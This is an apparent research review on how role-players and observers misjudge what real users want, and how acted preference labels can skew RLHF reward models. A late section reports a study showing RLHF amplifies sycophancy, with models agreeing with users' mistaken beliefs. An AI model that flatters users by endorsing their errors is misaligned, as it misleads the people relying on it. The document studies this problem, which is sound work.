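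*Creating scripted video-vignettes in an experimental study on two empathic processes* (Gehenne, Christophe and colleagues, 2021) examined how viewers judged a doctor. The researchers filmed a surgeon giving a patient good or bad news after a cancer operation. In one version of each scene, the surgeon acknowledged the patient's feelings. In another, he gave fuller information and involved the patient in planning. In a third, neutral version, he did neither. 116 laypeople and 46 cancer patients each rated one video.

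Patients and stand-in raters gave equivalent assessments of all but the neutral consultations. They also reported different emotions. Gehenne and colleagues conclude that patients' own experiences affect how they assess a consultation. A plausible explanation is that anyone can recognize an obviously kind remark, but a plain, correct statement leaves more to interpretation, and people who have been patients interpret it differently. However, each of the six videos was rated by only eight patients on average, so the study could have missed differences between the groups on the other consultations.

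Nearly all contractors would notice if a chatbot's reply openly dismissed a death. They may be less able to tell how a bereaved person would take a competent reply that is neither warm nor cold, and many of the replies a well-trained model produces for comparison could be like that.

### Judges who have been harmed

Raters' experience seems especially likely to matter when a doctor has to admit a mistake. For *Video-Based Communication Assessment of Physician Error Disclosure Skills* (2022), White, King and colleagues had 20 trainee doctors record what they would say to a woman with a new breast lump, whose clinic had overlooked a warning on her mammogram a year earlier. An actor played the woman in three short videos. She asked about the old test in the first, was frightened in the second, and could not trust the clinic in the third. Raters listened to the answers and scored, for instance,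 whether they would feel the doctor was honest and sincerely sorry.

Eight of the raters were patient advocates who had suffered a serious medical injury or seen one in their family. The other 42 were laypeople from an online crowdwork site. The advocates were stricter, giving an average score of 3.19 out of 5 compared with the laypeople's 3.55. But the two panels largely agreed on which doctors had done well, with a correlation of 0.82.

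That correlation is about as high as it could have been. Correcting for unreliable scores, using White and colleagues' own estimates of noise, shows that two panels of this size would reach only about 0.82 even if they had the same underlying ranking of the doctors. With a sample of 20 doctors, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.6 and 0.93. Still, this is good evidence that people without the experience can rank responses in the same order as people who have it.

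With the three videos, scores from eight advocates had a reliability of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for eight laypeople. White and colleagues estimate that 12 laypeople and nine videos would be needed to reach 0.75. Much of the difference between the groups came from how the researchers assigned the raters. Each advocate rated all 20 doctors, so a harsh advocate lowered every doctor's score. Each layperson rated only four, so some doctors could get harsher raters than others. If a different set of advocates had rated each doctor, their reliability would have been about 0.63 by the same calculation. Preference data avoid this source of noise when the same person judges both replies.

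The advocates came through the patient committee of an organization that promotes open discussion of medical errors, so they were not a random sample of harmed patients. Their median age was 57, and their strictness could reflect their age or their familiarity with what a good apology contains, as well as their injuries. They were also still observers, since none of them was hearing about their own mammogram. The study does not show how a real patient in the position of the woman in the videos would have rated the doctors.

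White and colleagues considered harmed patients the ideal source of feedback for doctors in training because physicians and patients have different ideas about what a good disclosure contains. People who judge as patients may also notice things that expert examiners overlook. In an earlier study that van Vliet and colleagues reviewed, 111 laypeople watched five consultations from a clinical examination, and their satisfaction did not correspond to the examiners' checklist scores.

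Patients harmed in hospital are hard to recruit because hospitals are reluctant to release their details and the patients often do not want to relive what happened. A developer looking for recently bereaved raters would face a similar problem, and the people willing to compare replies about grief may be those coping best.

### One AI system, rated by actors and patients

Both actors and patients have rated conversations with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google AI system that asks people about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. In the earlier studies, trained actors played patients from written cases and then rated the conversation. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 patients of a Boston clinic, who chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent-care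 appointment. The patients answered questions from the same rating forms as the actors.

Most patients rated AMIE favorably on nearly every question, including whether it was polite, listened to them and put them at ease. Neutral answers were most common on whether AMIE would keep patients' information confidential and whether it was honest and trustworthy. On each question, fewer than half the patients agreed, and most of the others were unsure.

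The actors in earlier studies rated AMIE higher on empathy and on how it handled their concerns. Brodeur and colleagues describe the actors' and real patients' ratings as broadly consistent, but they found that trust was consistently lower among real patients. They suggest that the lower ratings may reflect fundamental limitations of using simulated consultations to test AI systems that talk to patients.

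Trust is particularly hard for an actor to rate. A patient who has told a chatbot about a rash or a drinking habit has reason to wonder who will read it. An actor has disclosed an invented medical history, so a leak would not harm them. They can report whether AMIE sounded trustworthy, but they have not had to trust it. Role-players who produce preference data likewise have little reason to prefer the reply that asks for fewer private details.

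Clinicians rated the conversations consistently higher than the patients did on four questions that both groups answered, about understanding and addressing the patient's concerns, showing empathy and protecting the patient's welfare. Three physicians read each transcript, and Brodeur and colleagues used the middle rating. AMIE's middle rating was the top mark for addressing concerns in all 98 conversations that entered the analysis, and for empathy in 92. These ratings also had a ceiling effect, so they could not have shown which of two good conversations the patients would prefer.

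Hartigan and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction. In their study, patients rated their doctors far higher than outsiders did, while here patients rated the AI lower than outsiders did. The outsiders were laypeople in one study and physicians in the other, which could explain some of the reversal. Patients may also be reluctant to criticize a doctor they depend on, but not a chatbot. Whatever the cause, developers cannot correct observers' ratings by adding a fixed amount taken from medical research.

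### Why the AMIE comparison is uncertain

Brodeur and colleagues did not set out to compare actors with patients, and much else changed between the studies. They used a newer system and, after 50 conversations, switched from one version of Google's Gemini model to a faster one. If the newer models were better, the patients' lower ratings are even more striking.

The task also differed, because Google had instructed AMIE to leave treatment to the clinic's staff. More than 20% of patients answered that they could not rate it on questions such as whether it had provided an appropriate treatment plan, so lower ratings on those questions are not evidence that patients are harder to please than actors.

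Other parts of the design probably raised the patients' ratings. The patients knew that a physician was watching every conversation through a shared screen. Afterward, before the patient filled in the survey, the physician talked to them, answered questions and corrected any mistakes AMIE had made. A patient worried by one of the suggested diagnoses may have felt much better after discussing it with the physician and given AMIE some of the credit.

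The patients were also a selected group. They had agreed to try a medical chatbot, owned a laptop or desktop computer, and did not need emergency care. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone who came about their mental health. The study therefore offers no evidence on mental health conversations, where role-players' preferences seem most likely to differ from patients'. Someone pretending to have a sore knee may want much the same from a chatbot as a patient who has one, but this is less likely for someone pretending to be in despair.

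These differences bias the comparison in opposite directions, and their net effect is unknown. A fair test would use the same version of AMIE with the same instructions for both groups, have actors portray the complaints that real patients had brought to it, and survey actors and patients before anyone else spoke to them.

### When two kinds of stand-in disagree

Newer research on AMIE still uses actors. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 15 professional actors perform each of 100 medical cases once with AMIE by video, once with AMIE by text, and once with a primary care physician by video. The actors rated each conversation, and 20 other physicians evaluated the recordings.

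The evaluating physicians scored AMIE's video consultations higher than the human doctors' for empathy (82 to 71 out of 100) and for fostering a relationship (80 to 69). The actors, who had taken part in the conversations, did not share this clear preference for AMIE's manner. Their empathy ratings did not differ significantly between AMIE and the human doctors, and they leaned toward the doctors on building rapport and partnership, though not significantly.

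The disagreement shows that a developer could reach different conclusions about a system's bedside manner depending on whether role-players or observers rated it. Because both groups were stand-ins, it does not show which was closer to a patient's view. The actors may have noticed things that are hard to judge from a recording. In interviews, they said the human doctors had a more natural rhythm of conversation and made more of a personal connection. But the actors could also hear that AMIE's voice was synthetic, and knowing they were talking to a machine may have affected how much rapport they felt.

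The human doctors were at a disadvantage because Nagda and colleagues had asked them to turn off their cameras to match an AI system that had no face. The researchers also left out conditions that actors could not portray, such as skin diseases. The actors averaged about 20 consultations each, which gave them a basis for comparison that a patient with one appointment lacks. This may also have made them judge conversational technique rather than whether the conversation helped.

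### Raters who do not know the user's circumstances

An actor at least knows the character's age, history and worries from the written case, while observers of a chatbot conversation often know only what the user typed. Even observers who are good at imagining how other people feel may misjudge a reply because they don't know something about the user.

This matters for safety ratings as well as preferences. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) introduces the term "user welfare safety" for how well a model's advice avoids financial, psychological or physical harm to the particular person who acts on it, given that person's circumstances and vulnerabilities. Most safety tests instead look for content that would be dangerous for anyone to receive, such as instructions for a weapon.

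The study mainly tests how much safety scores for the same advice change when only the judge is given information about the user, and whether the change is greater for more vulnerable users. It also tests whether scores improve when users disclose some of their circumstances in the prompt, as they realistically might, so that the model has this information too and can give different advice.

Suppose the mourner asks only about the usual dose of an over-the-counter sleeping pill. A rater who sees only that question and a correct answer has good reason to call the answer safe. A rater who also knows that the user is recently bereaved, lives alone and has been drinking in the evenings may call the same answer unsafe because it does not mention alcohol or ask how the user is doing. Neither rater has misjudged what they were shown.

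Adding raters or telling them to show more empathy would not supply the missing fact. The developer could give raters a short description of the user, but it usually has none for a genuine conversation, and for an invented one it has to decide which circumstances to include. Raters who know more than the model did may also penalize it for failing to respond to something the user never mentioned. Giving raters this extra information is reasonable for finding out whether the advice could do harm, but it doesn't work well for deciding which of two replies made better use of what the user had written.

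## Why people misjudge situations they only imagine

Even a rater who knew every fact about the mourner would have to imagine being bereaved to judge the two replies as the mourner would. Psychologists have tested how well people imagine situations by comparing people who are in a situation with people who only imagine it. The errors can be large, and they don't all go in the same direction.

### Pain that looks smaller from outside

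The economist George Loewenstein described a "hot–cold empathy gap", in which people who are calm underestimate how strongly pain, fear or craving would affect them or someone else. Kellogg Insight's *Downplaying Social Pain* (2011) describes five experiments in which Loran Nordgren, Kasia Banas and Geoff MacDonald tested whether a similar gap exists for rejection.

The experiments used Cyberball, a computer game in which participants toss a ball with two other players they believe are people. The computer controls both players and can leave the participant out. Some participants received a third of the throws and others only a tenth. Afterward, they rated how unpleasant five events would be. Those who had been left out rated the two events involving rejection, such as not being invited to a party, as more unpleasant than the other participants did. The two groups' ratings of events involving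 disappointment, anger or fear did not differ. A bad mood does not explain this, because people who had just been told they scored below average on an intelligence test did not rate rejection as worse.

These ratings show that feeling rejected changes people's estimates, but not that it makes them more accurate, since someone who has just been hurt might exaggerate. Another experiment tested accuracy more directly. One person played and was left out while another watched. The player then reported how much it had hurt, and the watcher estimated the player's pain. Watchers who thought the player was on a different team underestimated the pain, while the estimates of those who thought they were on the same team did not differ significantly from the players' own.

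That result is encouraging for guidelines that ask raters to identify with the user, because a few words about teams were enough to close the gap. But a snub in a ball game is a small hurt that almost everyone has felt, and similar wording might help much less when a rater has to imagine the third week after a parent's death.

Memories of how an experience felt also fade. When the researchers asked players a week later how they had felt right after the game, those who had been left out remembered a better mood than they had reported at the time. A contractor who lost a parent ten years ago knows things about bereavement that other raters don't, such as which remarks from friends hurt, but may still underestimate how bad the nights were.

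In the last experiment, middle school teachers played Cyberball and then read about a boy bullying a girl. Teachers who had been excluded in the game thought the bullying was more painful for her, and wanted the school to give her more support and punish him more harshly. Misjudging a feeling can therefore change which response people choose. Kellogg Insight reports the direction of these differences but not their size, so the experiments cannot show how often a rater's choice would change.

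People can also overestimate feelings. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert study affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own future feelings. They and their colleagues describe how people expect an event to affect them for longer than it does, partly because they think about the event and forget what else will occupy them. A rater could underestimate the mourner's distress at three in the morning and overestimate how much of the next day the mourner spends grieving. If the mourner then asked for help with a work email, that rater might wrongly favor a reply that keeps returning to the death.

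### Expected anger and actual politeness

People also mispredict what they would do. Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, asked 197 women aged 18 to 21 to imagine a job interview in which a man asks whether they have a boyfriend, whether people find them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. They then invited 50 other women to what appeared to be an interview for a research assistant job. A trained interviewer asked 25 of them the same three questions and asked the other 25 questions that were equally surprising but not sexual, such as whether people find them morbid.

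| Response to the three questions | Women who imagined them | Women who faced them |
|---|---|---|
| Answered as if the question were ordinary | 32% | 52% |
| Asked why, or called the question irrelevant | 62% | 40% |
| Refused to answer at least one | 68% | 0% |
| Left the interview | 16% | 0% |
| Felt angry | 27% | 16% |
| Felt afraid | 2% | 40% |

Most of the women who asked the interviewer why he wanted to know had already answered him, and they asked only at the end, when he invited questions. With a sample of 25 women, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 14%, which is still far below 68%.

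The figures for feelings are less certain. The difference in anger is small enough to be due to chance. The women who imagined the interview described their feelings in writing, while those who went through it rated a list of emotion words, which may have prompted more of them to report some fear. But women asked the sexual questions reported more fear than women asked the merely surprising ones, and both groups used the same list. The sexual questions therefore frightened some women, and almost none of those who imagined them had expected to be afraid.

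The women who imagined the interview also seem to have misjudged why people confront someone. The angrier they expected to be, the more likely they were to expect to confront the interviewer. Among the women who were actually asked the questions, anger was almost uncorrelated with confronting the interviewer (.05), but those who were more frightened were less likely to do it (−.40).

Woodzicka and LaFrance had told the first group to write how they would react rather than how they should. This did not prevent the error, which suggests that a similar instruction in a contractor's guidelines would not either.

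Suppose a woman messages a chatbot during a break in such an interview. One reply helps her word a refusal and a complaint. Another helps her get through the next half hour and decide later what to do. Raters who imagine being her would probably expect to be angry and choose the first reply. But she may be frightened and want the job, and so prefer the second. The raters' choice could still be better for her in the long run, but it would be poor evidence of what she wanted at that moment.

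### Choices that cost nothing

The women who imagined the interview had no job to lose. Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the difference between what people say they would choose and what they choose when they have to face the consequences.

*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) compared real and imagined choices between money and another person's pain. The researchers gave each of 20 participants £20 and told them a person they had just met would receive 20 electric shocks. Participants could pay up to £1 each time to weaken or prevent the shock, and could keep what was left, multiplied by up to ten. They watched a recording of a hand receiving real shocks, which they believed was live video of the person they had met. Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do.

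Participants who had the money kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept some. Those who only read about it said they would keep £1.53 on average, and 7% said they would keep any. When the researchers described both versions to 88 other people, 74% predicted the opposite, that participants would keep less when the money and shocks were real. If people cannot predict which way imagination distorts a choice, asking raters to allow for the distortion could make their answers worse.

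Some of the gap may come from how the researchers asked the question. Readers of the short description considered the whole £20 at once, choosing between protecting the other person and keeping the money. Participants with real money made 20 small decisions, and it is easier to keep 60p than to say you would let someone suffer for £20.

FeldmanHall and colleagues tested three other imaginary versions in a follow-up, and the results support this explanation. People said they would keep more money as the situation became more concrete. In the most realistic version, 15 participants met the other person, felt a sample shock and worked through all 20 decisions, knowing that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. They did not keep significantly more or less than people with real money. With so few participants, the true difference could be about £3 in either direction, but that would be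 much smaller than the original gap of £11.

The follow-up is some of the best evidence for role-play, because it shows that people with nothing at stake can choose much as people with a real stake do if they go through the situation step by step. However, the participants had felt a mild shock themselves, and had held a £20 note or could easily imagine one. An AI company cannot prepare contractors to role-play bereavement by giving them a mild version of it first.

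The direction of the error depends on the situation. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations* describes an experiment in which participants could press a button to divert an electric shock from several mice to one. People who only imagined the choice were twice as likely to do nothing as people who stood in front of the cages. People facing the real decision took the option that would hurt fewer animals in this experiment, but the more selfish option in the experiment with money. In both experiments, people were more reluctant to cause harm when they only imagined the choice.

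Brain imaging also suggests that imagined and real choices differ. In *Differential neural circuitry and self-interest in real vs hypothetical moral decisions*, researchers scanned people as they made real and hypothetical choices between money and preventing a shock to someone else. Both involved brain regions associated with concern for others, but only the real choices activated the amygdala, which is involved in fear and other strong emotions. The scans don't show which choices are the better guide to what people value.

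A chatbot might advise someone to stop drinking, apologize to a brother or see a doctor about a lump. A role-player can approve of the advice without having to follow it, while a genuine user has to act on it and might prefer a reply that suggests a smaller first step. Ratings from role-players will therefore tend to favor advice that sounds right over advice that people can bring themselves to follow.

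### Could acting replace deception?

In the 1960s and 1970s, social psychologists argued over whether role-playing could replace deception in experiments. Many well-known experiments depended on deception. In Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, a researcher told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. Critics thought such methods were unethical, and some proposed telling participants the truth and asking them to behave as if the situation were real. The psychologist Jonathan Freedman objected in 1969 that this would yield only people's guesses about how they would behave.

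Milgram's own work gave Freedman's side some support. Woodzicka and LaFrance recount that he described the situation to educated people, who predicted that most participants would disobey. In the experiment, however, 65% of participants went on to the strongest shock.

In *Role Playing*, Movahedi (1977) distinguishes this kind of prediction from active role-play, in which people act in a scene and respond as it unfolds. Even supporters of role-playing mostly agreed that prediction was a poor substitute for an experiment. They defended active role-play instead, and their best example was a 1972 study by Don Mixon, who followed Milgram's procedure closely but replaced the shock generator with a paper diagram. Six of Mixon's ten participants acted as if they were giving increasingly severe shocks. That is close to Milgram's 65%, although with ten people the true rate could be anywhere from about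 a quarter to almost nine-tenths.

Movahedi doubts that Mixon's result explains much, even if the numbers match. Milgram's participants may have obeyed because the researcher had authority over them, while Mixon's may have continued because their role seemed to require it. Movahedi also doesn't accept an actor's involvement as proof of realism. People in role-plays do sometimes tremble, shout or cry, but the cause may be something other than the condition the researchers want to study.

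The objection applies to chatbots too. A role-player who has just spent a long conversation playing a bereaved person may feel real sadness, and may then prefer the listening reply for the same reason a mourner would. But they may also prefer it because it gives them a better scene to play. Both motives lead to the same choice, so the data would look valid. The choices would differ if a third reply offered practical help with the funeral, which a mourner might need but a role-player would not.

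In the terms of this dispute, people who role-play a conversation with a chatbot are active and observer raters are not. The history gives more reason to trust role-players than raters, provided the role-play is specific enough. Mixon's participants followed a detailed procedure, and FeldmanHall and colleagues closed the gap in their study by having people experience each step. A one-line instruction to "be someone who is grieving" provides neither a detailed procedure nor the experience of each step.

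*Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2020) recommends that role-plays used to forecast decisions match the actual situation as closely as possible in the choice of players, the description of the situation, the instructions for each role and how the session runs. The choice of players seems to matter least, since a 1977 review of political role-playing found similar results with experts and novices. That may not hold for emotional situations. Much of what a negotiator does follows from the interests of the side they represent, which written instructions can state. But instructions can't make a role-player feel the grief of someone whose mother has died.

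### When there may be no preference to record

In all these cases the rater has an opinion, even if it differs from the one they would have in the actual situation. Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether raters have an opinion at all, and they sort answers into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to choose. A constructed preference is put together on the spot from whatever stands out to the rater, so it may change when the wording does. A measurement artifact results from a fault in the procedure, such as a rater misunderstanding the task. Only the fourth type, a genuine preference, reflects an attitude the rater already holds.

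To see how often each type occurs, researchers searched the PRISM collection for people who had rated exactly the same reply from the same model at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of the 44 cases they found as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive.

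These shares cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't mean that more than half of all ratings are non-attitudes. The classification is also partly circular, because the researchers called a case a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a plausible preference about the content. However, PRISM's participants judged replies to messages they had written themselves. Contractors who judge replies to strangers' messages have even less reason to hold a preference in advance, and may more often judge by whatever is easiest to compare, such as length or formatting.

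Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

They then asked whether inconsistency affects the labels developers would use. The more consistent half of the raters rated prompts as 13.19 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −.65. If unreliable raters are also more lenient, averaging will not cancel their errors, and the final labels will be too lenient.

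That interpretation depends on what counts as inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by type of harm and measured how much a person's ratings varied within each group, relative to random selections of that person's ratings. They did not compare repeated ratings of the same prompt. By their measure, someone who gives 5 to a question about antique muskets and 100 to a request for a bomb recipe looks less consistent than someone who gives both a 90, but the first person may be making a sensible distinction. The lenient raters could therefore include some of the most careful ones, and a developer who removed them might be selecting for strictness rather than genuine preferences.

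The practical effect is also smaller than it first appears. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters who decide by majority whether a prompt is harmful. They report in the main text that removing the less consistent raters changes the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, they report 17 changed verdicts when only the more consistent half votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does. The total of 28 would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If the 18.6% figure combines both counts, removing the less consistent raters alone changes the verdict on about 11% of prompts.

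Consistency checks would not catch most of the errors described above. A woman who expects to refuse to answer an offensive question would probably predict the same a month later, because asking her again would not show her how the actual situation would change her mind.

### Reasons people give for wanting help

Asking people what matters to them can also mislead. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 office workers pairs of invented emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help them answer. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. After 15 choices, the participants ranked these four features by how much each had mattered.

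People ranked urgency as the most important feature on average (2.06), just ahead of effort (2.18). In the 750 choices, however, effort was the only feature that clearly predicted which email people picked, and urgency had no overall relationship with their picks. A rule that weighted the features by people's rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, fewer than a rule that weighted all four equally (58.9%). A rule with weights that Lai and colleagues derived from the choices themselves predicted 61.3%, but it had an advantage because it was tested on those same choices.

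Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should trust behavior over self-reports, but the behavior in their study was also hypothetical. Participants played a project manager at a large technology company, and nobody had to answer any of the emails. They could judge effort fairly well from the page because they could see that one email needed a long report and another a yes or no. They could also read that a report was due that evening, but they did not feel the deadline. Urgency may have had little effect on their choices for the same reason that calm people underestimate fear. If so, participants could have been right that urgency matters to them at work, and their choices in the study could be the misleading evidence.

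The study still supports asking raters to compare specific replies instead of describing what they want in general. When participants explained each choice as they made it, they mentioned urgency in 20.3% of their explanations. When they looked back at the end, 66% of them mentioned it. A developer who surveyed people about what makes a good reply to a mourner would probably get similarly tidy answers, shaped by what seems reasonable to say.

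### When imagination should be a good guide

No one has tested all these causes together on chatbot replies, so any rule about when to trust imagined judgments is partly a prediction. The kind of question probably matters most. Raters can check whether a reply gives the correct dose of a sleeping pill without imagining anything, though they may need expertise. Judging a reply's manner takes some imagination, but people share many ideas about what sounds rude or kind, and laypeople largely agreed with patients harmed by medical care about which doctors had apologized well. It is much harder for raters to judge whether a reply would calm them or whether they would take its advice, because the answer depends on a state they are not in.

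Familiarity should help if the experience is common and recent. Most contractors have been annoyed by a long answer to a short question, and can tell when a reply would annoy someone else. Fewer have sat in an interview wondering whether a refusal would lose them the job. Past experience helps, but after a week the Cyberball players already remembered theirs as less unpleasant than it had been.

Intense feelings are hard to imagine even when the situation is familiar. Almost everyone has slept badly, so a contractor can judge replies to someone who wants to stop scrolling on their phone at night. A mourner may also ask about sleep, and the contractor may draw on the same experience without noticing that the problem is different.

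How much is at stake for the user similarly affects how well stand-ins can judge advice. They should be reasonably good at choosing between two ways of explaining a recipe, because trying either takes little effort. They should be worse at judging advice to leave a partner or report a manager, since the user would have to live with the consequences. If raters must judge such replies, the evidence favors having them work through a detailed situation and choose at each step, instead of reading a summary and saying what they would want. This should help more when raters lack details of the situation than when they lack the user's fear or grief.

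## How errors in acted feedback reach the trained model

A person playing a user can misjudge how the user feels and still pick the reply the user would have picked. Such errors harm training only if they change the choices that developers record. A simple model shows which errors do.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Let x be the conversation so far, y a possible reply, and u(x, y) the value a genuine user would place on that reply. A stand-in's value for it can be written as

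s(x, y) = a(x) + b(x) · u(x, y) + d(x, y) + noise

Here a(x) is any harshness or generosity that the stand-in applies to every reply in the conversation. The factor b(x) is how strongly the stand-in reacts to what matters to the user, where 1 means as strongly as the user does. The term d(x, y) is a bias that stand-ins tend to share for or against a particular reply. Noise covers slips that vary from one judgment to the next and average out to zero.

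When the stand-in compares two replies, only the difference between their values counts:

s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂) = b(x) · [u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₂)] + [d(x, y₁) − d(x, y₂)] + noise

The term a(x) has dropped out, so uniform harshness does no harm. A positive b(x) can change the strength of the preference but not its direction. Apart from noise, only a difference in d between the two replies can reverse the order.

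Suppose the mourner writes that they no longer see the point of getting up. One reply asks directly whether they are thinking of suicide, and the other offers sympathy and advice about sleep. The numbers in this example are invented. A genuine user values the direct question 0.6 more than the other reply, so under the Bradley–Terry rule they choose it 65% of the time. The question looks intrusive to stand-ins, and this bias, b(x) = 1, lowers the difference to −0.4, so they choose the direct question only 40% of the time.

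A smaller bias might not reverse the order. With a bias of 0.4, a difference of 0.2 would remain, and 55% of stand-ins would still choose the direct question. But if b(x) were only 0.5, because the stand-ins felt little of the user's urgency, the same bias would outweigh the remaining 0.3, and only about 48% would choose it. Indifference alone doesn't reverse the order, but it allows a smaller bias to do so.

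### More labels and mixed labels

A single acted label has a 60% chance of recording the wrong preference. Collecting more labels makes the wrong result more likely, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias. The majority of 25 role-players would favor the wrong reply about 84% of the time, and the majority of 101 would do so about 98% of the time. The majority of 25 genuine users would favor the right reply about 93% of the time.

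Many developers would have some labels of each kind. If a share f of them is acted, the proportion favoring the direct question is

(1 − f) × 65% + f × 40%

This reaches an even split when f is about 60%. With a higher share of acted labels, the pooled data favor the wrong reply.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same calculation to a different possible error, in which distressing work changes what raters prefer. They add that raters who share an employer and working conditions may also make similar choices. In their illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average less precise but doesn't shift it, so a developer could have both biased data and much less evidence than the number of labels suggests.

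The 60% threshold applies to a single pair of replies, and the result can be less intuitive when a reward model learns from comparisons among many. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that influences raters but is missing from the reward model's input, which usually includes whether the rater was acting. They prove that standard training then ranks replies by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average probability of beating each of the others.

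Suppose 60% of labels come from stand-ins who always prefer the sleep advice, and 40% from genuine users who always prefer the direct question. If these are the only two replies, the advice scores higher. Adding two bland replies can reverse this. If stand-ins rank the bland replies last and genuine users rank them between the direct question and the advice, the direct question beats the advice in 40% of comparisons and each bland reply in 100%, an average of 80%. The advice beats each of the other replies in 60%. The direct question now scores highest, although most labels still favor the advice when the two are compared directly. A developer therefore cannot pick a safe proportion of acted labels without knowing which other replies were compared.

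The effect of acted labels on a behaviour also depends on their share of the comparisons that bear on that behaviour, rather than their share of the whole dataset. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) examines why training leads models to agree with users' mistakes. It shows that only comparisons between a reply that agrees with the mistake and one that corrects it can create a gap in reward between the two kinds. By the same reasoning, only pairs in which one reply asks about suicide and the other does not can teach a reward model whether to favour asking. Acted labels could make up only a tenth of a dataset but still account for nearly all of those pairs.

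A few wrong labels can matter a great deal if they are concentrated on one kind of request. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on about 186,000 pieces of feedback extracted from users' follow-up messages in WildChat. Some users had complained when a chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request, and the researchers corrected about 572 such labels, or 0.3% of the total. Without that correction, the smaller reward model's accuracy on test items where refusal was the right response fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. These labels came from genuine users and were biased against safe replies, not against what the users wanted.

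### How training enlarges a small preference

When developers train the language model to produce high-scoring replies, they usually add a penalty for moving away from its original behavior. In the ideal case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe, training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(r/λ), where r is the difference between their scores and λ is the strength of the penalty.

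The table applies this to the mourner, assuming that the original model was equally likely to write either reply and that λ is 0.1. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented.

| Share of labels that are acted | Labels favoring the direct question | Difference in reward | Trained model asks directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 0.60 | 99.8% |
| 25% | 58% | 0.34 | 97% |
| 50% | 52% | 0.09 | 72% |
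| 70% | 47% | −0.10 | 27% |
| 100% | 40% | −0.40 | 2% |

Raising the acted share from 50% to 70% changes the labels by only five percentage points, but it shifts the trained model from usually asking to usually not asking. With acted labels alone, four in ten stand-ins prefer the direct question, but almost no user receives it. A stronger penalty would reduce the effect, and actual training doesn't reach this ideal. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that nobody has measured the size of the bias they describe in practice.

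Experimental evidence supports the prediction that a difference in reward pushes behavior toward the higher-scoring kind of reply. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, the kept reply agreed with the user's mistake more often on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

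Role-players might be less likely than genuine users to reward agreement with a mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more in replies to their own prompts because they may share the prompt's mistaken belief, but nobody has tested this. Role-players who type a belief they do not hold would lack that motive.

### Requests that are missing from the data

Even if role-players judged every reply exactly as genuine users do, the reward model could still learn the wrong preference from the wrong mix of requests. Suppose that in direct requests, users ask for help with sleep and want only that, so just 30% prefer a reply that also asks about their safety. In indirect requests, users ask about the dose of a sleeping pill and mention in passing that they have stopped seeing friends, and 80% prefer the reply that asks about their safety. Half of genuine requests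 are indirect, but role-players tend to state their problem, so only 50 of 1,000 acted comparisons are indirect.

A simple reward model that cannot tell the two kinds apart learns one preference for both. In the acted data, 32.5% of choices favor asking, so the model learns not to ask, although 55% of choices would favor asking in genuine use.

Reweighting can correct this. The developer gives each indirect comparison a weight of 10 and each direct comparison a weight of about 0.5, because indirect requests make up 50% of genuine requests but only 5% of the acted ones. The weighted figure is then 55%, the correct value. However, it is less precise, because half the result now depends on 50 comparisons. The 1,000 records contain about as much information as 190 drawn from genuine requests.

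If role-players wrote no indirect requests, reweighting cannot correct the omission because there are no examples to give more weight. The reward model will still score replies to indirect requests, but it will be extrapolating from direct ones, and collecting another million direct requests would not test those scores. A reward model that can tell the two kinds of request apart removes the need for reweighting when indirect requests are rare, but does not help when they are absent.

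Reweighting is an established way to handle distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies it to reward models. As training changes how a language model writes, its replies become less like those that people compared. The method gives more weight to old comparisons whose replies the current model would be likely to write, then retrains the reward model. This improved the final models in tests on summaries and chatbot replies.

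They can calculate the weights because they have both versions of the language model and know how likely each is to write a given reply. The requests are the same for both versions, so their probabilities cancel. But the requests differ between acted and genuine use, and no formula gives their probabilities, so a developer would have to estimate from logs how often genuine users write each kind.

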